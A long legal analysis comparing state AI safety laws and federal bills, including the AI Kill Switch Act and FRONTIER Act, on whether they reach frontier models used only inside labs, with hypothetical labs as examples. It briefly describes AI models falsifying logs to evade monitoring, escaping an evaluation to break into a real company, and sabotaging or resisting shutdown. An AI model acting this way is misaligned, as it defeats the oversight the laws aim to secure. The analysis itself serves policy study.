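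The reporting deadlines vary more than the definitions. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident". New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and in New York the 72 hours can also run from when the developer reaches a firm conclusion. For an internal-only model, the most likely incident is probably deception, which must show materially increased catastrophic risk to meet the definition. Whether it does is a matter of judgement, so a lab could investigate for weeks under California's wording before deciding that it had discovered an incident. The other two states leave less room for delay. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

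Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The ban is not limited to published documents or deployed models. An executive could violate it by telling investors that the company had no model capable of serious cyberattacks when the executive knew it had one in-house. Saying nothing would not violate the ban, and a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

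California and Illinois, but not New York, protect whistleblowers at every frontier developer. This could matter more for internal-only models than for products, because usually only employees see internal models. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes safety researchers but may exclude an engineer who happens to notice a problem. Other staff have to rely on general whistleblower law, which Illinois amended to protect any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith.

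Large developers in California and Illinois must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and brief directors every quarter. California's SB 53 and the Illinois law state this requirement in nearly the same words, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists the channel among the ways Illinois goes beyond California.

### Two labs with internal-only models

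Two hypothetical labs show how these duties combine. Juniper earned $4 billion in 2026 from a hosted model. It keeps a stronger model for its own engineers and has no plans to release it. The engineers work in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. Rowan has raised $3 billion from investors and has no revenue. It has trained one frontier model, which its staff use only for research and to build the next one. It also has employees in all three states. No company controls Rowan, so it has no affiliate whose revenue would count.

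| Duty | States | Juniper's internal-only model | Rowan's internal-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All three | No | No |
| Safety framework | All three (Illinois from 2028) | Yes | No |
| Internal-use risk summaries | All three | Yes | No |
| Disclosure statement | New York, Illinois | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | All three | Yes | Yes |
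| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | All three | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | California, Illinois | Yes | Yes |
| Attorney General's civil penalties under the act | All three | Yes | No |

Juniper must file its disclosure statements in New York and Illinois by 1 January 2027. Its published framework has to cover the stronger model, at least in general terms. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March its staff discover that the model has been falsifying logs during ordinary work to avoid monitoring, and they agree at once that this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Juniper must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by 23 March. If it also assessed the model's internal-use risk during the first quarter, it would have to send New York a summary by the end of April. In 2028 an auditor would check, under Illinois law, whether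 Juniper had followed its own rules. The public might still know nothing specific about the model, because the incident report and the summary are confidential and Juniper can redact the audit report to protect trade secrets or security.

If the same thing happened at Rowan, the company would have to file the same incident reports by the same deadlines. But it would have no framework to follow and no summaries to send, and neither New York nor Illinois would have it on a register. Officials would probably not know that Rowan had a frontier model until it reported an incident.

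Rowan would also face no civil penalty under the three acts for failing to report, because their penalty clauses mention only large developers. An attorney general might try to use a general consumer-protection or unfair-competition law, since the acts leave duties under other laws in place. In California, the most serious threat to a lab like this under SB 53 may be a lawsuit by a covered employee whom it punished for speaking up. Once the employee showed that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, Rowan would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

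Legislators chose a revenue threshold with the aim, stated in SB 53's findings, of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is also easier to check than technical skill, but it fails as a proxy for Rowan, which is small only in sales. The threshold also takes effect late, because it is based on revenue from the preceding calendar year. If Rowan started selling access in March 2027 and earned $700 million by December, it would become a large developer only on 1 January 2028. It could therefore release its first public model with a basic transparency report and no published risk assessment.

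### What New York's office may add

Of the three states, New York has given its regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), the most latitude. A July 2026 release from Governor Hochul, EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, describes a broad remit over digital safety, with large frontier developers as the office's first task. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire on 21 September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

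DIGIT opened its registration portal in November. Infobae had reported in September that registration would be compulsory that month, but the deadline is 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers reported that a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks.

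An office can use guidance, without a rule, to set deadlines that a statute leaves open. The statute here sets a three-month interval but no dates, so the 30-day deadline comes only from the department's guidance. The National Law Review compliance guide that reported this deadline was written after the Attorney General announced her AI unit, and it mentions no proposed regulation, but that is only weak evidence that DIGIT had not proposed one.

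Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules to implement the act. Whether it could use this power to redefine "deploy" to include internal use is a question of administrative law. The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. Examples include requiring developers to provide follow-up information after an incident and to send the office their frameworks, which the act itself only requires them to publish. This sentence appears to let the office impose such requirements, because it comes under the heading "Rulemaking authority" and would have little purpose otherwise. But "may consider" is an odd way to grant a power, and a developer could argue that considering a requirement is not the same as imposing one.

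A clause in section 1428 may be more useful for internal-only models. It provides that the disclosure statement "shall contain all the information required by the office". DIGIT could use this to ask each large developer for a list of the frontier models it operates in New York, including those it has never released, and the date staff began using each one. DIGIT would not have to change any definition, because the act already forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model without filing. A developer might object that the statute's own list covers only owners, addresses and contacts, and that a model inventory is a different kind of information. The clause would still be a firmer basis than "may consider", though it would not reach Rowan, which doesn't have to file.

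The shutdown switch that Hochul has been considering is harder to fit into these powers, because it would be neither a report nor a publication and the act contains no shutdown duty for a rule to implement. The legislature would most likely have to add that duty.

### California and Illinois leave less to their offices

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but only the Legislature can adopt them. The department must review these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The list doesn't include "deploy", so the review need not consider whether internal use should trigger a transparency report.

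The review could still help with a lab like Rowan. SB 53 directs the department to aim for a definition of large developer that applies to "well-resourced" ones, and Rowan has $3 billion in the bank. The department might therefore recommend a test based on funding or spending on computing power. It must also favour definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. Verification is difficult for internal-only models, because outsiders have little to check when a lab sells and announces nothing. Spending on chips or electricity might be easier to trace than the number of operations in a training run.

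SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services (OES) even less power over coverage. OES must set up channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries, review the incidents and publish anonymised totals, starting on 1 January 2027. The act lets OES make rules only to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer could then meet the federal standard instead. The act gives OES no general power to define terms such as "extensively" or "loss of control", though OES can influence practice through how it designs its forms.

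California's law had been in force for more than ten months when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still described choices to make "at the beginning of implementation". One of them is which companies the policy should cover. It is fair to say that the state as a whole faces this choice, but under SB 53 only the Legislature can make it. The agencies have more influence over another of the choices, how to sort incoming information about incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined OES, and others connected with the report have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

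*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The argument is strongest for released models, because customers, researchers and rivals can compare a lab's published claims with the product. For models used only inside a lab, the public gets a general framework and, in Illinois, a redacted audit. The specific information goes to a few officials who may have limited power to act on it.

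SB 315 contains no general rulemaking clause. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers it, may prescribe the disclosure form and, as in New York, decide what information the form requires. An earlier bill, which the Illinois General Assembly received in February 2026, would have had another department review the definitions and recommend updates, much as California does. Under the enacted law, the agency may instead recommend changes in an annual report, the first of which is due in January 2029.

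All three states let a developer comply with a designated federal standard instead of the state's own. In California and New York, this replaces only the incident-reporting duties. In Illinois, the agency can designate a federal standard for the whole act, and a developer counts as complying with the act to the extent that it meets that standard. The federal measure must require independent audits and address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to SB 315, but the conditions don't mention internal use. If Congress passed an audit law whose duties began at release, Illinois officials would have to decide whether a law that left out in-house models could be substantially equivalent. If they decided that it was, they could designate it on the agency's website without adopting a regulation, and a lab like Juniper might be able to stop sending its internal-use summaries.

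## Federal bills and the AI Kill Switch Act

Congress has not passed a law that Illinois officials could designate in place of the state's own. Members have introduced or circulated several proposals, some bipartisan, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could make it into final legislation. Members also disagree about whether federal rules should override state ones. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced in the next one.

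The federal proposals differ from one another more than the three state laws do. The state laws all start with the training of a very large model, while drafters of federal bills have also tried triggers based on sales, users, spending and the company's market value. Only some of these triggers cover a lab that never releases anything.

Coverage under the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, starts with running a model for customers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. A House draft dated 13 July contains a full coverage test. House records list the introduced bill under the same official title as the draft, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (November 2026) gives the same thresholds, deadlines and penalties. Individual phrases may still have changed between the draft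 and introduction, which matters because the bill's scope depends on a few words.

### Running, offering and earning

Under the draft, a company is a "covered entity" only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes that technology available to a third party through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".
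- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from that technology in the preceding calendar year.

A covered technology is an AI system whose development took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. Computing gets cheaper, so $100 million buys more operations each year. If the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses prices on the day it checks, a model could drop out of coverage without anyone changing it.

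A lab with only internal models does not meet the test. Cedar, the hypothetical company that runs its model in-house, operates a covered technology but offers it to nobody. Its grocery sales don't count either, because the revenue has to come from the technology, whereas the state laws count revenue from any source. Rowan, with $3 billion from investors and one in-house model, also does not meet the test.

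Alder, which publishes its weights and hosts nothing, is also not covered, though this is less clear because a download is arguably a "similar mechanism" for making a model available. Courts usually read a catch-all phrase like this in light of the examples before it, and in both examples the model stays on the operator's servers. Alder would also struggle to earn $500 million from weights it gives away.

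The test applies regardless of who trained the model. A cloud company that hosted Alder's model and earned $500 million from it would be a covered entity, although New York's RAISE Act would place no duties on it. A software company that built a product on another lab's model might also be covered, since it operates a system that incorporates one. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a lawyer at Reed Smith read the bill as targeting frontier developers and "the initial systems builders", and expected few companies to reach the revenue threshold. A systems builder that did reach it could switch off its own product but not the lab's servers. Its duty may well be limited to that product, because the draft requires a company to be able to stop a covered technology "of such covered entity", a phrase that causes more trouble for closed labs.

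### A lab that sells one model and hides another

Juniper, the invented lab from the state-law comparison, earned $4 billion from a hosted model and keeps a stronger one for its own engineers. The hosted model clearly makes Juniper a covered entity, but it is less clear whether Juniper must also be able to shut down the stronger model and report incidents involving it.

On a narrow reading, the bill covers a model only if that model is itself offered. The conditions for coverage all refer to "such technology", so a single model has to meet all of them, and Juniper is a covered entity only with respect to that model. Broadband Breakfast assumes this reading when it describes covered systems as those offered to third parties. Two of the four required capabilities concern users' access, which gives the reading some support. Fairness is another argument for it, since it would be odd to regulate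 Juniper's in-house model but not Rowan's if the two were equally dangerous.

On a broad reading, the hosted model makes the company a covered entity, and the duty then applies to every large model the company has. The draft requires the capability to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", with "a" rather than "the". The definition of covered technology depends only on what the computing cost, not on whether the company offers the model.

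The revenue condition is another reason to prefer the wide reading. Suppose Juniper releases a new flagship model in March 2027. Juniper earned nothing from that model in 2026, so on the narrow reading the shutdown duty would not cover it until January 2028 at the earliest, and Juniper may have replaced it by then. A shutdown law that usually left out the newest models would make little sense. On the wide reading, the duty would cover the flagship from its release, because the older model already makes Juniper a covered entity.

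A defender of the narrow reading could reply that "technology" means a product line, so the predecessor's revenue counts toward the new flagship. The draft gives this reply some support by using the term AI "system", which is looser than "model". But the reply may also bring Juniper's hidden, stronger model under the draft. If that model is the next version in the same line, it is part of the technology that Juniper sells.

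The wide reading therefore seems to fit the text better, though it's hard to be confident. A careful lab would probably plan for it anyway, because the draft allows penalties of up to $2 million a day and keeping a working off switch for a model with no customers costs little. Incident reporting would be the more contested duty, because it would force a lab to tell DHS about a model it might not have disclosed. The sponsors could settle whether hidden models are covered by adding a few words to the duty.

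### Definitions that DHS must update every year

Either reading could change. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Director of DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, "shall update by rule" the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. A company could therefore be covered one year and not the next. New York's office, by contrast, doesn't have to adopt any rules.

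The draft lists factors that the Secretary must consider:

- whether compliance costs might unduly burden small businesses;
- the need to cover entities whose activities could advance AI capabilities in national security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities;
- the capabilities of the technology, its deployment, and how its model weights "are made available";
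- anything else the Secretary considers relevant.

The national-security factor gives the best basis for covering labs that use their models only internally. It refers to an entity's "activities", and Rowan's staff could advance a model's hacking ability without having a customer. A Secretary persuaded by this could drop the third-party condition, or add a separate test that covers labs spending above some amount on computing. It is unclear whether a court applying administrative law would accept so large a change under a power to "update" a definition.

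The factor about weights could lead DHS to add developers like Alder, because people can download and misuse their models, or to leave them out, because a developer can't stop copies on other people's machines. Early versions of SB 1047 drew the latter objection. If DHS did add Alder, it would have to decide whether a downloaded copy is still a technology "of" Alder. If it is, Alder can't comply. If it isn't, the duty covers only the copies Alder runs itself, and the rule achieves little.

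DHS would also have only 90 days to issue both the rule requiring shutdown capability and the updated definitions, so officials would be writing the duties while still deciding who owed them. A 60-day comment period like New York's for formal proposals would take up most of that time. Voluntary standards for shutting down a model are due at 180 days, three months after the binding rule they would presumably help companies follow.

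The Secretary can't change by rule the exemption for an entity that operates a covered technology, or makes one available, "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". A university or charity that trained a very powerful model for research would therefore be exempt, however dangerous the model. Cedar couldn't use the exemption, since it runs a business with its model. Rowan is a closer case. It sells nothing, and the draft doesn't define "non-commercial", but its investors expect a return and its staff are using the model to build the next one. Rowan would certainly argue that this is non-commercial, but I would be surprised if a court agreed.

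The exemption is also loosely worded, because it applies to an entity that makes "a" covered technology available only for non-commercial use. Under a literal reading, Juniper could give one large model to universities, sell another to everyone else, and claim that the academic model exempted the whole company. A court would surely reject this, but DHS should still address it in its rule.

### The July 2026 incident as a test case

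The draft of the bill is dated eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the incident probably didn't shape the wording, which would explain why the bill fits the incident so badly. The break-in, which Broadband Breakfast calls "the breach behind the bill", may have sped up the bill's introduction, since Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after the disclosure.

OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered entity. It is less clear whether the break-in was a "covered incident", which would require a report within 15 days and allow DHS to issue an emergency order. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the event "unprecedented", but the company could still argue on several grounds that it wasn't a covered incident.

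OpenAI's most obvious argument is that the event wasn't a covered incident, because a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". According to OpenAI, the event "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". DHS would have the better argument, that the test ended when the model escaped, as in the earlier example of the hacking exercise. But OpenAI would still have a case, because the draft doesn't say whether "outside" refers to the place or the purpose of a test.

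Next, DHS would have to show that the event was one of the listed kinds of incident. One kind requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, which nobody appears to have alleged. Others involve a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The most promising for DHS is the loss-of-control scenario, which requires an unintended goal. OpenAI did intend its models to pursue exploitation, though presumably not against a real company. DHS would have to persuade a court that targeting a real company made the goal different from the one OpenAI intended.

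The break-in also involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The reporting duty wouldn't apply to that model if coverage is read narrowly.

DHS would need to win on testing, on the kind of incident and on the unreleased model. If, for illustration, it had a 60% chance on each and the questions were independent, it would win all three only about one time in five. An incident can therefore be likely to fall outside a law even when each argument against coverage is fairly weak.

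The yearly rulemaking wouldn't fix this. DHS could rewrite "covered entity" and "covered technology" to include unreleased models, but the rulemaking mandate doesn't cover the definition of "covered incident", so the testing exclusion there would stay as Congress wrote it. Congress could fix the exclusion by specifying that testing does not include effects on computers whose owners haven't agreed to take part.

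### Arguments over a federal switch

Rep. Lieu, the bill's sponsor, says in his office's announcement that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as executing financial transactions or controlling transport systems. He argues that some of these systems may resist human intervention, so people need a reliable way to stop them and the government needs clear authority to order a shutdown. Moran presents the bill as compatible with rapid progress. In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Lieu similarly says the bill would not dictate how companies build their models or prevent them from developing new ones. Rep. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who opposes a moratorium, also supports requiring a kill switch.

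FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports some of the disagreement over a kill switch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorses human-controlled switches for emergencies. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants the companies that own the models, not any government, to control the switch. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, calls a switch "not enough" and would focus on continuous automated monitoring.

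Kennedy's objection applies to only half of the bill, because someone who distrusts government shutdown powers could still support the duty to build a switch. The company would hold the switch and could use it at any time. DHS could order the company to act only after determining that a covered incident had occurred and consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, and the action ordered would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail automatically if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

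Gates's point is harder to answer, especially for closed labs. A switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it, and with an internal-only model that knowledge depends entirely on the lab's own staff. The draft requires a report after a company "becomes aware" of an incident but contains no duty to monitor. On the other hand, the risk of disrupting customers is a good reason for caution about shutting down hosted models, but it does not justify leaving out internal ones.

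The July draft does not make developers legally responsible for harms caused by their software, although FOX 13 also reports that the bill would. The draft penalizes only violations of its own requirements, so a company that kept a working switch, filed its reports and obeyed orders issued under the bill would owe nothing under it for the damage its model did.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hoped to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. In January he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber, so the idea is likely to return even if this bill expires.

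### The FRONTIER Act starts from training

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on the same day that Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. A copy dated the day before defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. This is close to the state definition, and it covers a lab that has never released anything.

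The bill's higher tiers are based on AI development spending as well as revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, over the past 36 months, had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, counting its affiliates. A very large one had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The large tier's revenue threshold is a tenth of the states' threshold and is measured over three years instead of one.

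Rowan would still stay out of the large tier while it had no sales, because the test requires both revenue and spending, but it would enter the tier soon after it began selling. Suppose Rowan had spent its first $1 billion, started selling access on 1 March 2027 and earned $70 million a month. The bill applies the test on the first day of every month, so Rowan would be large on 1 April and would need a safety framework about 90 days later, once the bill's first-year grace period had passed. Under the state laws, it would not become large until 1 January 2028.

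The bill places firmer duties on large developers' internal use of models than the state laws do. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments to determine "whether to internally utilize" a model. This requirement omits the word "extensively", which gives labs so much room under the state laws. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the developer must send the Commerce Department a summary of "an assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Unlike the states' "any assessment", this wording seems to imply that there will be one. Very large developers must also hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months. The bill expressly extends that work to internal use.

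Even before it had any revenue, a lab in Rowan's position would face more under the federal bill than it does under state law. Every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and would be subject to the $1 million daily penalty, whereas the states penalize only large developers for failing to report. The federal definition of an incident also includes loss of control and theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt. Its exception for testing covers only deception, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

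The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the Kill Switch draft, this would let the government act before an incident. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. An order would normally cover modified versions too, so a lab couldn't avoid it by fine-tuning and renaming the model. The summary describes this power as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills, lawyers would have to work out how much of DHS's emergency power survived.

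Some parts of the bill are weaker for in-house models. As under the state laws, a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model. The ban on false statements applies only to that report, so an executive could mislead investors about an in-house model without violating it. A lab that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may also send its report to the Commerce Department and defer publication. This may be sensible for restricted previews of models with dangerous hacking skills, but it delays public access to the report.

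The definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting error. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", while the state laws cover control directly or through intermediaries. Hazel Holdings owns Hazel Labs and Hazel Services directly, so the three companies might not be affiliates under the literal text. Hazel Labs could then stay below the revenue threshold by leaving all the sales to Hazel Services.

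The Commerce Department would have much less power over coverage than DHS would under Lieu's bill. A new under secretary for AI security could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the department couldn't extend coverage to those models by rule. It could make internal-use duties more demanding through the minimum requirements for frameworks, which it would have to issue within 180 days, but it couldn't extend those duties to a lab below the large tier.

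LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Science Committee. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The text is likely to change. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. That would matter to a lab like Juniper, which could exchange three sets of state duties for one federal set under the bill as introduced.

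### Users, sales, spending and company value

Other proposals use quite different facts to decide who is covered, and several are still outlines.

| Proposal | Main trigger | Covers an internal-only lab? | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Running a model for outsiders and earning $500 million from it | No, unless DHS changes the definition | House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Training above 10^26 operations; higher tiers by revenue and spending | Yes | House committees; Trahan is revising it |
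| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094 | Providing use of a model or services from it | Probably not | Sent to House committee in March 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 | Training at or above 10^25 operations | Yes | Committees in both chambers |
| SAFE AI Act | Being a "frontier lab", with details to come | Unclear | Outline of 19 November 2026 |
| National AI Charter Act | Being an "AI company", which is undefined | Unclear | Framework of 1 October 2026 |
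| Anthropic's draft | Revenue, or $1 billion in research spending | Yes, if it spends enough | Company proposal |
| Dean Ball's draft | 25 million monthly users | No | Private draft |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's framework | Using AI to develop new models | Probably | Advocacy proposal of October 2026 |

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, H.R. 8094, would cover anyone who "provides use of or services from" a foundation model that meets any one of several tests, including more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or training above 10^26 operations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write rules on what companies must disclose "before commercial deployment" and afterwards. It would be a strained reading to say that Rowan "provides use of" its model when its own staff use it as an internal tool. Juniper's hidden model would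 probably fall outside the disclosure rules too, because they concern each model "provided by the entity".

The FTC could update the numerical thresholds in H.R. 8094 but not the word "provides", so it would have less discretion than DHS to cover labs that only use their models internally. The bill also exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the phrase. If Alder published its weights but kept its training data secret, it would have to argue that its model still qualified as "fully" open-source.

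A threshold based on user numbers excludes closed labs even more clearly. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, drafted a proposal with a threshold of 25 million monthly users. A lab whose only users are its own employees would fall far below that. Such a threshold is reasonable for protecting consumers from products they use every day, but it doesn't work for risks that arise from what a model can do, since a few hundred engineers may be running the most capable model in the world.

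Under Anthropic's draft, a developer can qualify through either revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Rowan could therefore qualify with no revenue, whereas the FRONTIER Act's large tier would still require $50 million in sales. A lab's accountants have some say over what counts as research, but spending is probably still the best simple way to identify a well-funded lab that hasn't started selling.

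The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act reaches furthest into closed labs. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would pause the training and modification of systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. That threshold is a tenth of the one the states use, and the duty applies long before release. During the pause, a lab also couldn't deploy a system it had not yet released. The new department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year.

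Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to hold a federal charter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones would apply to a new authority. Company value is a promising measure for a lab like Rowan, whose investors have already valued it. But the framework doesn't define "AI company", though Rowan presumably is one. Cedar sells groceries, and if training a model for its own use made it an AI company, the framework's ban on owning retail businesses would force it to give up either its grocery business or its model training.

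The SAFE AI Act may become the main bipartisan alternative. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and would leave states free to go further. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, speaks of companies showing they've done their homework before systems "go into wide use". That sounds like a duty tied to release, but a bill could also treat use by thousands of employees as wide use, so the bill text will have to settle which meaning applies.

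A proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Labs do this work in-house, so a duty to disclose it could apply whether or not they release the model that helps. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act similarly includes disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Rowan's only model does this kind of work. But the drafters would have to decide what counts as little human involvement. If an engineer clicks "approve" on each of a model's experiments without reading them, a lab could claim that a person was involved throughout.

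## How far an agency may extend a definition under US law

Under the Kill Switch bill, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update its definition of a covered company every year. New York's office can already write rules under the RAISE Act. Either agency might try to cover labs that the legislature's wording leaves out. A lab could then sue, and a judge would decide whether the statute gave the agency that power. Federal courts would apply doctrines that the Supreme Court has reshaped since 2022, while New York and California have their own limits.

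### Who decides what an unclear word means

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept a federal agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the words differently. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now use their own judgement to find a statute's best meaning. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially one that it adopted when the statute was new and has held ever since, but only as far as it persuades them.

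*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates the difference with a case about electric motors. A federal law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but defined the phrase loosely. In 2010 the department defined it as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The court found the law ambiguous and deferred to the department. The department would have a harder case today because the law contains no express instruction to define the term. A court would probably choose the better of the two readings.

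A similar dispute could arise under the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, the pending bill that would cover anyone who "provides use of" a large model. Suppose Congress passed it and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decided that a lab provides use of a model to its own staff. Before 2024, the FTC would have needed to show only that the phrase was ambiguous and its reading reasonable. Now it would have to convince a judge that this was the best reading of the phrase, which it probably isn't.

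*Loper Bright* gives agencies more discretion where Congress has delegated a choice to them. Some statutes expressly let an agency define a term, such as a wage law the Court cites that exempts certain paid companions "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". Others let an agency fill in details, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate". In these cases, the judge decides the limits of the agency's power and whether it reasoned properly within them. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* notes that courts still review such policy choices deferentially, and that judges may now find such delegations more readily. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026) lists how strictly judges should enforce the limits among its unresolved questions.

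The Kill Switch bill expressly directs DHS to update two definitions, so a lawsuit would mainly concern the limits of that power. *Loper Bright* would not control a lawsuit over the RAISE Act, because it interprets the federal Administrative Procedure Act. New York's courts have their own rules on deference.

### Big questions and broad powers

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court first used the name in 2022, when it rejected a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. Mondaq's *Justices Roberts And Gorsuch Cast Doubt On The FTC's UDAP Rulemaking Authority* lists other policies that failed for lack of clear authorisation, including student-loan forgiveness and a national halt to evictions.

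The justices disagree about when the major questions doctrine applies. In February 2026 the Court held that an emergency-powers law did not let the President impose tariffs. But only two other justices joined the part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine, according to Mondaq's *Major Questions, Major Drama*. Three more reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Roberts also rejected an exception to the doctrine for emergencies and foreign affairs, as SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reported. That passage is not a majority holding, but DHS still could not count on national security to keep the doctrine out of a case about AI.

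The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thinks that defining "frontier AI" could plausibly be a major question in some settings. Its paper describes a hypothetical licensing law that requires a federal bureau to set and update the technical conditions that make a model "frontier". For ten years the bureau uses a threshold based on training compute. Then a new kind of system reaches the same capabilities with far less compute, and the bureau adds a capability test to cover it. A court sceptical of regulation might reject the new test even though the law's wording seems broad enough to allow it. Extending a law from models on sale to models in use would be a similar change in kind, but raising a threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations would not.

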